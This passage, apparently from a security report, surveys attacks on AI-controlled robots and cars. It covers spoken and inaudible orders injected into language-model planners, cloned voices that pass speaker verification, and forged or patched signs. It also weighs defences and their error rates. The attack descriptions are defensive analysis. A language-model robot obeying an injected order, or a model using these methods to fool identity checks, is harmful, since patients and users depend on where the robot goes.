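| Wake word | Starts the system when someone says a set phrase | To know the phrase |
| Speaker verification (optional) | Compares the voice with an enrolled person's | A voice that is similar enough |
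| Transcription | Turns speech into text | Speech that the software can recognise |
| Planner | Turns the text into a task | An order the robot is able to carry out |

Only speaker verification checks who is speaking. The software starts processing speech when it detects the wake word, but anyone who has overheard a nurse using that word can repeat it.

Transcribing a spoken order removes the evidence of who gave it. An order to take a package to Ward 4 produces the same text whether it comes from the pharmacist, a visitor or a loudspeaker. A planner that receives only this text cannot check who gave the order. Other software has to check the voice while the recording still exists and send the result to the planner with the text.

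*RIPA* (Dorzhiev, 2026) describes a simulated robot that has no such check and is built with ROS 2, a widely used collection of robot software. Whisper, OpenAI's transcription program, turns sound from the robot's surroundings into text. A language model uses the text to choose an action, which ordinary software converts into wheel speeds. The transcript reaches the language model through the same internal channel as words that the camera has read from objects, so the model receives no record of who spoke or whether the words were spoken or printed.

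*A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* (2023) reports that developers have deployed speaker verification, which checks who is speaking, to protect voice control systems from malicious commands. This does not show which robots or cars on sale have the check. An owner may not be able to tell from daily use, because a robot would obey her with or without it. She would have to consult the maker's documentation or ask someone else to give the robot an order.

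### Orders in any voice

Dorzhiev tested what happens without a check. He wrote three attack texts, each containing both the right destination and the attacker's, and turned them into speech with Google's standard synthetic voice, which doesn't imitate a particular person. The speech recognition model Whisper transcribed each recording once. He then submitted each transcript 30 times to the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which controlled a wheeled robot in a simulator. An attack succeeded if the robot moved towards the attacker's destination.

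Two of the texts succeeded in all 30 runs, and the third succeeded in 29 and failed once because of a timeout. When given an ordinary order as a control, the robot never went to the wrong place. Whisper had badly garbled the third text, with a word error rate of 91.7%, which means there were almost as many wrong, missing and added words as words in the original. The language model still recovered the attacker's meaning, so transcription errors do not reliably protect a robot.

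The 90 attack runs used only three different transcripts and one model. They show that the model responds consistently to the same words, but not how it would respond to the many things a stranger might say. When Dorzhiev submitted similar texts to five models without the audio step, two of them resisted one text in all 100 runs but obeyed the other two texts every time. A filter he placed in front of the planner blocked known attack phrases but missed some reworded or disguised orders. It examined only the words, so it could not have distinguished the pharmacist from a visitor who gave an ordinary order.

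The test also had no separate order from an authorised user. A single message contained both the right destination and the wrong one, and the model selected the wrong one. A harder test would check whether a stranger can redirect a system while its user is speaking.

*Piggybacking on Perception* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 11 audio language models, which take sound directly instead of a transcript, would follow harmful orders from a synthetic voice. The models acted as software assistants, not robots, and could request actions from more than 50 simulated tools. Each test recording mixed a user's request with a harmful order in a different, synthetic voice. The researchers recorded which actions the models requested, and another language model judged whether the assistant had followed the attacker, the user or both.

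The ten attack methods fell into three groups. The published rates average 76% for sounds pitched too high for people to hear, 57% for audible speech that a user might not follow (such as a foreign language), and 34% for speech distorted to resemble noise. The table shows averages over all ten methods.

| Model | User's request fulfilled, no attack | User's request fulfilled, under attack | Attacker's order followed |
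|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 93.0% | 41.0% | 69.1% |
| Qwen3-Omni-Flash | 93.5% | 34.6% | 45.1% |
| GPT-4o Audio (preview) | 83.0% | 29.3% | 49.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 42.0% | 10.1% | 27.0% |
| Average of all 11 | 76.0% | 25.2% | 49.4% |

Gemini 3 Pro's two results under attack add up to more than 100%, so unless the judging model made mistakes, the assistant carried out both the user's order and the attacker's in at least 10% of trials. A user who checked only that her own request had succeeded would miss those attacks, as would the hospital that checks only whether each delivery arrived.

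Liu and colleagues suggest that better models may be easier to attack because they pick up more from the sound. Flash-Lite followed the attacker least often, but it also fulfilled fewer than half of its users' requests when nobody attacked it. Qwen3-Omni-Flash is a clear exception. It was the most capable of the 11 models when nobody attacked it, yet it followed the attacker less often than average.

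A second voice can do harm even when the model does not obey it. The least successful method, a kind of whisper, led the models to follow the attacker in only 5.8% of trials, but the share of users' requests they fulfilled still fell from 76% to 23%. The experiment had no control with harmless background speech, so much of this fall may come from two people talking at once, which is common in a hospital corridor.

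The researchers also tested a phone with a built-in voice assistant, the Doubao AI Smartphone, with 20 volunteers from their laboratory. Inaudible orders succeeded about 60% of the time, and few of the volunteers noticed anything. In a separate physical test at half a metre, the average success rate across methods fell from 69% when the source faced the microphone to 28% when it was turned 90 degrees. These rates may not apply to robots, which have different microphones, make noise as they move and often stand farther from the speaker.

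Neither study needed a cloned voice, because the systems followed orders from an attacker who did not sound like the user. In the terms used for signs, the audible orders are injections. The inaudible ones are injections that also deceive only the machine, because a person nearby cannot hear them.

Speech can also exploit flaws in a robot's software, as the security group DARKNAVY demonstrated in 2025 on a humanoid robot made by the Chinese company Unitree. The demonstration is not evidence about cloning, because the attack did not depend on whose voice the robot heard. Speaker verification would help against such an attack only if it rejected the speaker before the faulty program processed the speech. Repairing the program would remove the flaw regardless of who was speaking.

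### How a copy is made and checked

Suppose the hospital adds speaker verification, so that the robot obeys only the pharmacist. An attacker now has a use for her voice.

A typical cloning system has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns a recording of the pharmacist into a speaker representation, a list of numbers that captures features such as her tone, accent and rhythm. The decoder combines this representation with new content to produce speech. In text-to-speech, the content is a written sentence. In voice conversion, it is a recording of someone else, which the system changes to sound like her.

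Speaker verification begins with a similar encoder. The pharmacist enrols by recording some speech, and the system turns the recording into a vector a. When someone gives a spoken order, the system turns that speech into a vector b and calculates the cosine similarity of a and b, the same measure that CLIP uses to match pictures with phrases. If the similarity is at or above a threshold, the system accepts the speaker as the pharmacist. A higher threshold keeps out more impostors but also rejects the pharmacist more often, for instance when she has a cold or a trolley rattles past.

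Engineers train the encoder to give similar vectors to recordings of one person and different vectors to recordings of different people. It learns to ignore changes in wording, microphone and background noise, because these don't identify the speaker. The training doesn't require it to distinguish a live voice from a copy. A cloning program is built to reproduce the features that distinguish one speaker from another, so the better the copy, the closer b comes to a and the more confidently the verification system accepts it. The system is designed to determine whose voice a recording resembles. Checking whether a living person produced the sound requires a spoofing detector or a liveness test.

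Researchers use speaker verification to check the quality of their clones. *When Fine-Tuning is Not Enough* (2025) describes a collection of synthetic speech for testing detectors. The researchers cloned each participant's voice under four conditions, one of which used a single reference sentence, and ran the results through a verification model. Every clone scored above 0.70, which they took as a sign of high fidelity. They did not set that threshold for a real access system, so the result doesn't show how often such a system would accept the clones. But it suggests that one recorded sentence may be enough to produce a voice that a verification model rates as very similar to the original.

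### How often the check accepts a clone

Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, measured how often a voice verification model accepted cloned speech. They trained three freely available cloning programs on 20 minutes of recorded speech from each of 50 Mandarin speakers, then generated 20 minutes of synthetic speech per person with each program. They set the model's threshold so that it accepted the wrong person only once in 10,000 attempts when people used their own voices.

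| Type of cloning program | Average similarity to the real speaker | Clones accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Text-to-speech, first program | 0.598 | 56.2% |
| Text-to-speech, second program | 0.679 | 82.7% |
| Voice conversion | 0.558 | 43.1% |

Even the least successful program raised an impostor's chance of acceptance from one in 10,000 to 43.1%. If a robot allowed three attempts, and their outcomes were independent, at least one would succeed 82% of the time. Attempts with the same clone would probably tend to fail together, so the real figure would be lower, but a limit on attempts would still be sensible.

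A stricter threshold would only partly solve the problem, because the scores of genuine speakers and good clones overlap. Hong and colleagues put the typical similarity between two genuine recordings of one speaker at 0.6 to 0.8. They do not publish the threshold, but clones averaging 0.558 passed slightly less than half the time and those averaging 0.598 slightly more than half. If the scores were spread evenly around their averages, the threshold was probably close to 0.58. Raising it to 0.7 would stop many more clones, but it would also reject the pharmacist whenever she scored between 0.6 and 0.7, which is within the normal range for a genuine speaker.

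The experiment used ECAPA-TDNN, a research model that Hong and colleagues trained on a public collection of speech, although the abstract describes the systems as commercial. The results therefore do not give the acceptance rate for any product. The paper also does not report how often the model rejected genuine speakers at the chosen threshold, which a hospital would need to know to judge whether the system was usable.

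The amount of recorded speech matters too. An attacker can easily find 20 minutes of a politician or a podcaster speaking, but perhaps not of a hospital pharmacist. The single-sentence clones described above suggest that an attacker may need less, though that study used a different verification model, and scores from different models are not comparable. The experiment also didn't use a loudspeaker or a robot. A clone played aloud in a corridor would reach the robot's microphone with echoes and noise, which could lower its similarity score, but the same noise would also lower the real pharmacist's score.

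*A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* notes that voice cloning requires no prior knowledge of the verification model, which makes the attack black-box and general. A good clone resembles the real voice in the features that any verification system has to use, so it should work on most systems, as should a plain copy of a stop sign.

### Comparing voices without enrolment

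Enrolment is impractical for a robot that serves visitors or changing staff. Liu and colleagues designed a defence that doesn't require it. Their software separates the voices in a recording and compares the speaker representation of the main voice with that of any second voice. If the second voice seems to belong to someone else and contains a meaningful instruction, the software blocks it.

The defence reduced the average success rate of the ten attack methods from 49.4% to 13.9%, calculated from the published figures. Its false alarm rate was at most 1.5% with background noise from a station, a street, a bus or a park, but rose to 14% in a cafeteria and 35% in a meeting with several people talking. A nurses' station may well sound more like the meeting than the park, and staff there would soon lose patience with a robot that queried a third of their genuine orders.

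Liu and colleagues acknowledge that cloning weakens this defence too. If the second voice is a copy of the user's, the two representations match and the comparison does not detect the attack. A recording of the user's earlier speech would have the same effect. The method also needs two voices in one recording, so it would have nothing to compare if the attacker waited until the user had finished and then spoke alone.

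### Models that take in the voice directly

A robot built around an audio language model receives the sound itself rather than only a transcript, so in principle it could judge both what the speaker wants and who is speaking. *AudioTrust* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for such models, tested whether they could serve as a voice check. In one test, a cloned voice gave the correct passphrase, and the model had to decide whether to let the speaker in. The results are rejection rates, so a higher figure means better protection.

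On average, the 13 models with valid results rejected 45% of the clones, but the rates varied widely. Qwen2-Audio rejected 92.5%, GPT-4o mini Audio 86% and GPT-4o Audio 83.5%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 11% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 10.5%. Models that anyone can download did no worse on average than the commercial ones.

A model that refused everyone, including the pharmacist, would reject 100% of clones, so a high rejection rate does not prove that a model can recognise voices. The benchmark also needs to measure how often the model accepts genuine speakers.

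In another authentication test, Li and colleagues mixed cloned or synthetic speech with background sounds such as those of a busy office, and the five commercial models rejected an average of 97%. Gemini 2.5 Pro also rejected 97%, even though it had admitted nearly nine in ten clones that gave a correct passphrase. In the passphrase test, it may have given more weight to the correct words than to the voice, but the two tests differ in other ways, so the cause is uncertain. If that explanation is right, the passphrase weakened the check, because the model accepted knowledge of a phrase as proof of identity, and anyone within earshot could learn the phrase.

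Stricter written instructions made all the models tested better at rejecting clones. Such instructions are easy to add, but they cannot supply an ability the model lacks, and newer research suggests that this ability is often missing. In *Large Audio Language Models for Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification*, Savelyeva, Perunova and colleagues (2026) asked models to confirm a speaker's identity when some of the speech was fake. Without special training, the models performed near chance. Training for this task closed the gap, although conventional systems that run separate speaker and spoofing checks still had advantages. A general audio model's ability to understand orders therefore does not yet justify removing a separate speaker check.

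### When the copy deceives an operator

An attacker can also use a cloned voice to deceive the person who controls a robot. Suppose the hospital's robots accept no spoken orders, and a dispatcher controls them from a screen. An attacker telephones in the pharmacist's voice and asks the dispatcher to send package 1041 to Ward 7 instead of Ward 4. The dispatcher believes the caller is the pharmacist and types in the change.

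This attack bypasses the robot's microphone, its transcription software and any speaker verification. The robot receives a valid order from a valid account, and its log correctly shows that an authorised person changed the destination, so the log alone would not reveal the deception. The dispatcher may also be able to do more than anyone who speaks to a robot in the corridor, such as redirect the whole fleet.

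*Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Hatami, Pham and colleagues, 2026) surveys threats to AI systems that control physical equipment. It warns that a cloned voice can impersonate an authorised operator and that convincing fakes can persuade a person to approve an unsafe action. Designers often add human approval as a safeguard against a machine's mistakes, but it is a weak safeguard if the person approving has only evidence supplied by the attacker.

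People are not very good at recognising cloned voices by ear. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Barrington and colleagues, in which listeners identified an AI-generated voice as artificial only about 60% of the time. They took the clone and the real person for the same speaker about 80% of the time. The second figure is more relevant to the dispatcher, who is probably considering only whether the caller sounds like the pharmacist.

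Those listeners judged short clips, whereas a working dispatcher may have a poor phone line and a busy shift, which could make her easier to deceive. But she may know the pharmacist well. She can also notice that a request is odd, which a similarity score does not measure. For example, medicine packed for Ward 4 rarely belongs in Ward 7. She can also hang up and call the pharmacy on its usual number. This works even against a perfect clone, because the real pharmacist can say whether she made the request.

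## How can a robot detect a forged sign or an altered label?

A robot's software can search the camera image for evidence of tampering, or it can check the sign or label against a source the attacker did not control, such as another sensor, a map or the road authority's records. Image checks work mainly against adversarial perturbations. A good counterfeit has no flaws to find, so software can detect it only by using outside evidence.

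### Searching for a patch

A computed sticker often has sharper changes of colour than the surface around it, or a texture that ordinary objects lack. A patch defence searches the picture for such regions and covers or smooths them before the picture reaches the robot's usual detector. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared nine such defences in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*. Their tests used 11 detectors and 94 patches designed to hide people, so the defences may rank differently for road signs.

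The scores below are average precision, which combines the share of people a detector finds with the share of its detections that are correct. A perfect score is 100. Without a defence, the average score was 30.7.

| Defence | What it searches for | Average score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| NutNet | Regions unlike those in ordinary pictures | 76.5 | 55.8 |
| PAD | Regions whose content does not fit the scene | 76.1 | 41.0 |
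| NAPGuard | Regions that resemble known patches | 75.9 | 46.9 |
| LGS | Sharp changes between neighbouring pixels | 71.6 | 29.6 |
| SAC | Regions that resemble known patches | 60.9 | 20.6 |

PAD took about 30 seconds per picture, too slow for a moving car, while NutNet was among the fastest. In photographs of printed patches, PAD also tended to mistake people for patches and erase them. Road signs could pose the same problem, because a sign, like a patch, is a compact, colourful shape with sharp edges.

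Finding patches accurately did not guarantee good protection. NAPGuard located them most precisely, but fewer attacks succeeded against NutNet.

Natural-looking patches, such as a picture of a dog, were harder to detect. NAPGuard raised the score from 36.6 to 79.2 against one conventional attack, but only from 73.5 to 81.3 against a natural-looking one. The higher starting score means that the natural-looking patch did much less harm even without a defense, so an attacker who wants to avoid detection may have to accept a weaker attack.

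Zheng and colleagues concluded that the defences failed on natural-looking patches because their training data contained too few of them. Retraining on a wider collection improved the scores by an average of about 15 points. The gains against entirely new kinds of patch were uneven. Against one kind, SAC's score rose from 4.2 to 71.3, but another defence, Adyolo, improved only from 18.3 to 22.4.

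The researchers then tried adaptive attacks, which they redesigned with full knowledge of each defence. SAC failed easily. LGS searches only for sharp changes, so an attacker could get past it by making the patch smoother. PAD held up well, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to its complexity, because this makes it hard for an attacker to calculate which changes would fool it. That is a weak reason for confidence, since someone may later find a way to do the calculation. Two other defences, Zmask and Jedi, search for properties that a patch needs in order to work, such as an unusually strong effect on the network. Removing those properties also weakens the patch, so there is better reason to expect these defences to last, although both scored below average in the main test.

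### Cleaning the whole image

Some defences alter the entire picture without looking for a patch. JPEG compression discards fine detail, and a median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of the pixels around it. Designers hope these changes will destroy the attacker's pattern but leave the sign readable.

Common defences have worked poorly on signs. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* tested nine of them on cropped signs, with four networks and three attacks. On the German signs, JPEG compression and median filtering each improved accuracy in only 2 of the 12 combinations of network and attack. With ResNet-18, compression raised accuracy against RP2 patterns by 8.7 percentage points but lowered it against shadows by 11.8. A shadow is large and smooth, so compression probably leaves it in place while blurring the digits.

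The paper's own method, LAMDA, changes the training instead of the picture, teaching the network to associate each sign with a written description of its shape, colours and symbols. It was the only one of the ten methods that improved accuracy in every combination, but the gains were often small. Under the RP2 attack, LAMDA raised ResNet-18's accuracy on the German signs from 50.4% to 54.8%. The researchers computed the attacks on other networks and did not adapt them to the defences, so an attacker who knew the defence might do better.

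### Masking with a guarantee

Adaptive attacks have broken many defences that looked good in their first tests. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) therefore describes a defence with a mathematical guarantee. The software covers part of the picture with a blank square, called a mask, classifies what remains, and repeats this with the mask in other positions. If the mask moves in steps of s pixels and the largest expected patch is p pixels wide, a mask p + s − 1 pixels wide will completely cover any such patch in at least one position.

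If every masked picture receives the same label, the software outputs that label. Otherwise, it takes each mask that produced a minority label and tries a second mask in every position. It outputs the minority label only if every picture with that added mask also receives it. If no minority label passes this test, the software outputs the majority label.

To see why this works, suppose a classifier labels a clean picture "stop" under every possible pair of masks. An attacker then adds a patch that fits under mask A. Mask A hides the patch, so the label is "stop" wherever the second mask goes. Mask B leaves the patch visible, and the classifier outputs "speed limit". Adding A to B changes the label back to "stop", so "speed limit" fails the test. If "speed limit" was the minority label, the software rejects it and outputs "stop". If "speed limit" was the majority label, the software still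 outputs "stop", because "stop" is the minority label and passes the test. The attacker cannot change this outcome with any pattern, even with full knowledge of the classifier and the defence.

Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures for which this guarantee holds. On ImageNet, a collection of everyday pictures in 1,000 categories, Xiang and colleagues' best version classified 83.9% of clean pictures correctly and had a certified accuracy of 62.1% against a square patch covering 2% of the picture.

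Road signs are much harder, as Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) found in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*. A dog is recognisable with part of it covered, but a mask over the middle of a speed-limit sign can hide the digits, making 30, 50 and 80 look the same. With one small network, a mask near the border caused errors in about 3% of pictures, while masks in the four central positions caused errors in 50% to 59%. The guarantee requires the network to label a picture correctly under all 666 single masks and pairs of masks, so it failed for all 651 speed-limit pictures in the test.

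The researchers then trained the networks on masked pictures, and half of the time they made sure that one mask was near the centre. They left PatchCleanser itself unchanged.

| Network and training | Clean pictures, correct with defence | Certified accuracy | Attacked pictures, correct without defence | Attacked pictures, correct with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, ordinary | 93.8% | 1.7% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
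| Small network, masked | 93.2% | 53.5% | 70.0% | 80.9% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 96.1% | 4.8% | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| ResNet-50, masked | 93.7% | 60.0% | 80.7% | 85.7% |

With ordinary training, the defence made the results under attack slightly worse. With masked training it improved them, but the loss of accuracy on genuine signs is larger than it appears from the table. An ordinary ResNet-50 with no defence classified 99.2% of clean pictures correctly, compared with 93.7% for the protected version. The protected version's error rate was therefore about eight times as high (6.3% against 0.8%).

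Saxena and colleagues got the 85.7% result with patches they designed to fool the undefended network. Patches designed to fool the defence could lower accuracy further, but not below 60.0% on the same pictures if they stayed within the size limit. The researchers added the patches digitally and did not test printed ones.

The guarantee covers only one square patch of limited size, so it does not cover a poster over the whole sign or a long shadow. It also applies only to labelled test pictures, because the calculation needs the correct label, so a car on the road cannot tell whether the sign in front of it is one of the protected 60%.

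The defence also takes time. In Xiang and colleagues' test, the version with 36 mask positions took 0.67 seconds per picture, and a car at 30 miles per hour travels 9 metres in that time. A faster version took 0.08 seconds, but certified accuracy fell from 62.2% to 44.3%. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reduces the computation by using one round of masks that covers each possible patch position several times. It reports certified accuracy up to 13.4 percentage points higher than PatchCleanser's, but on everyday pictures rather than signs. It also assumes a known patch size. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends PatchCleanser to pictures with more than one correct label, which are closer to what a robot's camera records.

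These methods label a picture but do not locate a sign within a street scene. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes DetectorGuard as the first defence to give detectors a guarantee against hiding patches. DetectorGuard reduced performance on clean pictures by less than 1%. When Zheng and colleagues tested it on pictures of people with a single patch, the YOLOv3 detector scored 32.2 without a defence, 68.5 with DetectorGuard and 87.4 with NutNet, which offers no guarantee. A buyer may therefore have to choose between better results against known attacks and a guarantee that covers unknown ones.

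### Comparing moments, models and sensors

A car's camera captures a sign many times as the car approaches, so the software can compare the readings. Some patterns, such as RP2 in Wang and colleagues' test, hide a sign from the software at long range but rarely at close range, so a sign that is detected late or whose reading changes is suspicious. This check misses a pattern that works over the whole approach, and it raises false alarms when a lorry or a branch briefly blocks a genuine sign.

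Software can also compare two different models' readings of the same picture. MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks*, trained vision-language models (VLMs) for driving tasks and found that their accuracy fell by less than 8% on average under attack, while conventional networks lost 33% to 74%. The researchers suggest running both kinds in parallel. A disagreement could trigger an alarm, because a pattern that fools one may not fool the other. But a VLM can also read text in the scene, so adding one may expose the system to visual injection.

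Other sensors help less with signs than with obstacles. LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses, can confirm that a pedestrian is in front of a car. Li and colleagues' survey of robot safety includes a detector that combines camera and LiDAR data and adjusts how much each one counts. But Pavlitska and colleagues point out that only a camera can read a traffic sign, so LiDAR cannot correct a misreading. Like radar, LiDAR can help expose a projection, but not a sign altered with stickers, because the stickers don't change its shape.

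An attacker who knows about a physical check may still find it hard to pass. *MirrorGuard* (2026) studies false obstacles rather than signs. A mirror can make a LiDAR record an object that isn't there, but in recordings the false returns were only 0.14 to 0.17 times as bright as the background at the same range. The defence checks for this dimness, so the researchers brightened the returns in simulation. An undefended car stopped for the false obstacle, while the defended car did not stop in any of ten drives. Brightening the returns was not enough because the defence also has other checks, including whether the object persists over time.

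### Exposing projected signs

Projected signs also look different from real ones to a camera. Nassi and colleagues designed a defence called GhostBusters for the phantom signs that fooled the Tesla and Mobileye systems. It uses four small neural networks, each of which judges one property of a detected sign:

- The light network checks whether the sign reflects light as a real one would.
- The context network checks whether the surroundings are plausible for a sign.
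- The surface network looks for a texture that does not belong on a sign, such as brickwork showing through.
- The depth network checks whether the sign stands out from what is behind it.

GhostBusters combines the four judgements in a final step. In the test, it caught 99.4% of phantoms with no false alarms. It cut the attack's success rate against seven road-sign detectors from 81.2–99.7% to 0.01%.

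A detector that raises no false alarms in a test may still raise some on the road. If the researchers had tested 1,000 genuine signs without a false alarm, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. They also tested GhostBusters against adversarial attacks. An attacker has to fool several networks that analyze different things, which should be harder than fooling one.

The context check would also have helped against the printed advertisements in *bAdvertisement*, which worked because the driver-assistance systems ignored a sign's colour and surroundings. But a solid forged sign on a post beside a road would pass the checks for light, context, surface and depth.

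### Filtering readable text

Visual injection needs a different defence, because the robot reads the text correctly. A text filter draws a box around each piece of writing, transcribes it, and applies a rule to determine whether it may stay. It then paints over any text that the rule rejects before the picture reaches the vision-language model (VLM).

Deciding which text to cover is the difficult part, since covering all of it would also hide the signs a robot needs. A list of banned phrases keeps those signs visible but can miss reworded orders, as Dorzhiev's filter for speech did. A list of permitted text is stricter. A hospital robot could accept only ward names, room numbers and arrows, so it would never receive a written order to change its task, though it would still receive a false ward name. The filter also fails if the VLM can read writing that the text detector misses.

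Another approach is to make written words influence the model less, for example by switching off the parts of CLIP that carry information about text. This reduces the errors but doesn't eliminate them, and it makes the model worse at reading, which the robot also needs to do. A designer could therefore use the modified model to identify objects and a separate program to read their labels. If the model identifies an apple but the label reads "iPod", the mismatch shows that something is wrong. This comparison can't detect swapped labels on two medicines in otherwise identical boxes.

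### Why a good counterfeit passes

The image checks described so far look for differences between the sign in the picture and a normal sign. Suppose a factory makes two identical stop signs. The road authority puts up one, and a stranger puts up the other at a similar junction. If the two pictures are the same, x₁ = x₂, then any detector D must give the same result for both, D(x₁) = D(x₂), so it either misses the forgery or raises a false alarm on the genuine sign. More training data and a better network cannot change this, because the picture does not show who put up the sign.

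*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) makes a similar distinction in an experiment that projected false lane markings onto a track, describing them as false features that "exploit the model's intended functionality rather than its vulnerabilities". A more robust classifier would read such features more reliably. PatchCleanser, for example, would help a car read a counterfeit stop sign as a stop sign even if someone put a sticker on it.

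Image checks can catch poor counterfeits, which may have the wrong lettering, colours or proportions. To detect a good counterfeit, the robot needs evidence about where the sign came from or whether it belongs in that place.

### Maps and inventories

A map check compares the sign with a record of the signs that should be at that location. It can expose a counterfeit stop sign where the record has none, a genuine sign that an attacker has hidden, and an altered speed limit. The quality of the fake doesn't matter because the check does not depend on the sign's appearance.

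If 2% of genuine signs differ from the map because of roadworks or recent changes, simply comparing signs with the map would wrongly flag 200 of every 10,000 genuine ones. Many of these are temporary signs, which a car must not ignore because they warn of workers, closed lanes and accidents.

The map also has to be independent of the sign. Some companies build maps from their customers' camera recordings. If enough cars pass a forged sign before anyone notices it, the forgery may enter the map, and later cars will find that the map and the sign agree. A record of the signs the authority installed avoids this problem if the authority keeps it up to date.

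Indoors, the building's owner controls both the signs and the records. A hospital could give its robots a list of every room label and its position, so that a "Ward 4" label outside Ward 7 would not match. Temporary signs are rarer than outdoors, and staff can add them to the list. Packages can be checked against an inventory in the same way, as with the recorded weight that exposed the swapped medicine labels. This check relies on facts recorded before the attacker had access to the package, so it misses any substitute that matches them all.

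### Signatures, road data and seals

A digital signature can show who issued a sign. The road authority keeps a secret private key and publishes a matching public key. It writes a message m that contains the sign's meaning, location, direction and expiry date, and calculates

σ = Sign(private key, m)

The sign carries a message m and its signature σ in a code that a camera can read. The car calculates Verify(public key, m, σ), which succeeds only if the holder of the private key signed exactly that message. Someone without that key cannot produce a valid signature for a forged stop sign, even if the sign looks perfect.

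The signed message in a sign's code must include the sign's location. Otherwise an attacker could copy the whole code onto another sign. A car that knows its own position accurately can then reject a copy placed anywhere else. The signature protects only the message in the code, so the car must also check that the message matches the face of the sign.

The main difficulty is the transition to signed signs. While many genuine signs have no signature, a car cannot reject a sign for lacking one, so an attacker could put up an unsigned sign. If 90% of genuine signs had signatures, a car that rejected unsigned signs would raise 1,000 false alarms per 10,000 genuine signs. A partial system could still help if cars required a signature only for signs that permit something riskier, such as a higher speed limit.

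Signatures would also cost money, because authorities would have to replace or relabel their signs, protect the private keys and cancel any that leaked. A camera would have to read the code's fine detail from far enough away for the car to react.

Temporary signs are again the hardest case. A road crew may need to close a lane within minutes, so it would need equipment that can issue signatures on the spot. Someone could steal that equipment, or move a signed board to another lane. Giving each signature a short expiry time and a precise location limits the damage. Police officers and breakdown crews will sometimes have to put out signs without signatures, and cars should not ignore them.

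An authority can also send its rules directly to vehicles as digitally signed data, by radio or over the internet. This gives the car a source that stickers cannot alter, and the authority can change a speed limit without replacing a sign. The system needs a reliable connection, and someone must enter every change promptly. Nassi and colleagues judged in 2020 that vehicle communication systems might reduce the opportunities for phantom attacks but would not eliminate them. One likely reason is that a car still has to respond to things nobody has reported yet.

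A tamper-evident label tears or leaves a visible mark when someone peels it off. It would have revealed the swapped labels on packages 1041 and 1042, if the robot's camera or a nurse had noticed the damage. An attacker can still stick a new label over the old one. Rough handling can also damage a label, and then someone has to open and check a good package. A digital signature from the pharmacy's computer stops an attacker from inventing a label's contents, but not from copying a genuine label, so the pharmacy would also need to check that each number appears only once. None of these measures catches a pharmacist who puts the right label on the wrong package.

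### One forged sign in 10,000

False alarms outnumber correct ones even more if forgeries are rarer than in the earlier hospital example. If there is one forged sign for every 10,000 genuine ones, a detector that catches 95% of forgeries and wrongly flags 1% of genuine signs will raise about 105 false alarms for every forgery it catches.

| | Number | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine signs | 10,000 | 100 |
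| Forged signs | 1 | 0.95 |

The detector catches 95% of forgeries but raises about 100 false alarms for each forged sign it encounters, so about 0.94% of its alarms are real (0.95 / (0.95 + 100)). A car that passes 200 signs a day would have about two false alarms a day and encounter a forged sign about once every 50 days.

Catching more forgeries would barely raise the share of alarms that are real. Even with a detection rate of 100%, only 0.99% would be. The false alarm rate matters much more. For half of the alarms to be real, it would have to fall to 0.0095%, or about one false alarm per 10,500 genuine signs.

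Two checks together can come close to this. If a second check has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, both will flag a genuine sign 1% × 1% = 0.01% of the time and a forged sign 90.25% of the time. About 47% of joint alarms would then be real, but the pair would miss nearly 10% of forgeries instead of 5%. Two image checks are unlikely to be this independent, because a faded or dirty sign may trigger both. An image check and a map check are a better pair for altered signs, since dirt does not change the map, but requiring both to agree would let a perfect counterfeit through.

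A fleet of cars can share the work of checking signs. If 1,000 cars pass the same faded sign and all raise an alarm, one inspector can check the sign for all of them.

### What a vehicle should do after an alarm

Most alarms will be false, so a sign that triggers one is probably genuine. Where possible, the vehicle should respond in a way that is safe whether the sign is genuine or forged. It should not ignore the sign or treat the alarm as proof of an attack.

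| Situation | Reasonable response | Danger of overreacting |
|---|---|---|
| The sign shows a higher limit than the map | Keep to the lower limit | The car may hold up traffic |
| The sign shows a much lower limit than the map | Slow down gradually and look for roadworks | Hard braking may cause a rear-end collision |
| A stop sign is not on the map | Slow down and stop if there is a junction, a crossing or a road crew | Stopping on a fast road is dangerous |
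| The map has a stop sign that the camera does not see | Prepare to stop as if the sign were there | The car may stop needlessly |
| A package does not match its record | Hold the package and ask the pharmacy | A patient may wait for urgent medicine |

A car can warn its driver, but the driver may have only a second or two to understand the warning, and will soon ignore a system that raises two false alarms a day. The car therefore needs to choose a safe speed before the driver responds.

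Attackers can also trigger the detector on purpose. Xiang and colleagues make this objection to an earlier defence, Minority Reports, which gives no label when it detects a patch. An attacker who wants to stop a car can simply show such a system an obvious patch. A robotaxi therefore needs a way to continue slowly using the map and its other sensors, or to pull over somewhere safe.

The vehicle should also save the picture, its position and the reason for the alarm, and send them to the operator or the road authority. Someone can then compare the sign with the installation record and take it down if it is forged.

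## How can a robot detect a cloned voice?

Speaker verification checks whose voice a recording resembles, so a good copy of the pharmacist's voice can pass. A spoofing detector tests whether speech is live rather than synthesised, converted or replayed. A robot can run both tests on the same order. It can also use evidence from outside the recording, such as the direction of the sound or a confirmation from the pharmacist's phone.

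### What a spoofing detector learns

Engineers train a neural network to detect cloned voices using examples of genuine and fake speech. The network gives each recording a score, and training adjusts the network until genuine speech scores high and fake speech scores low. The network learns whichever differences best separate its examples, without engineers specifying them. These differences may include slight traces left by a cloning program, such as unnaturally smooth changes of pitch.

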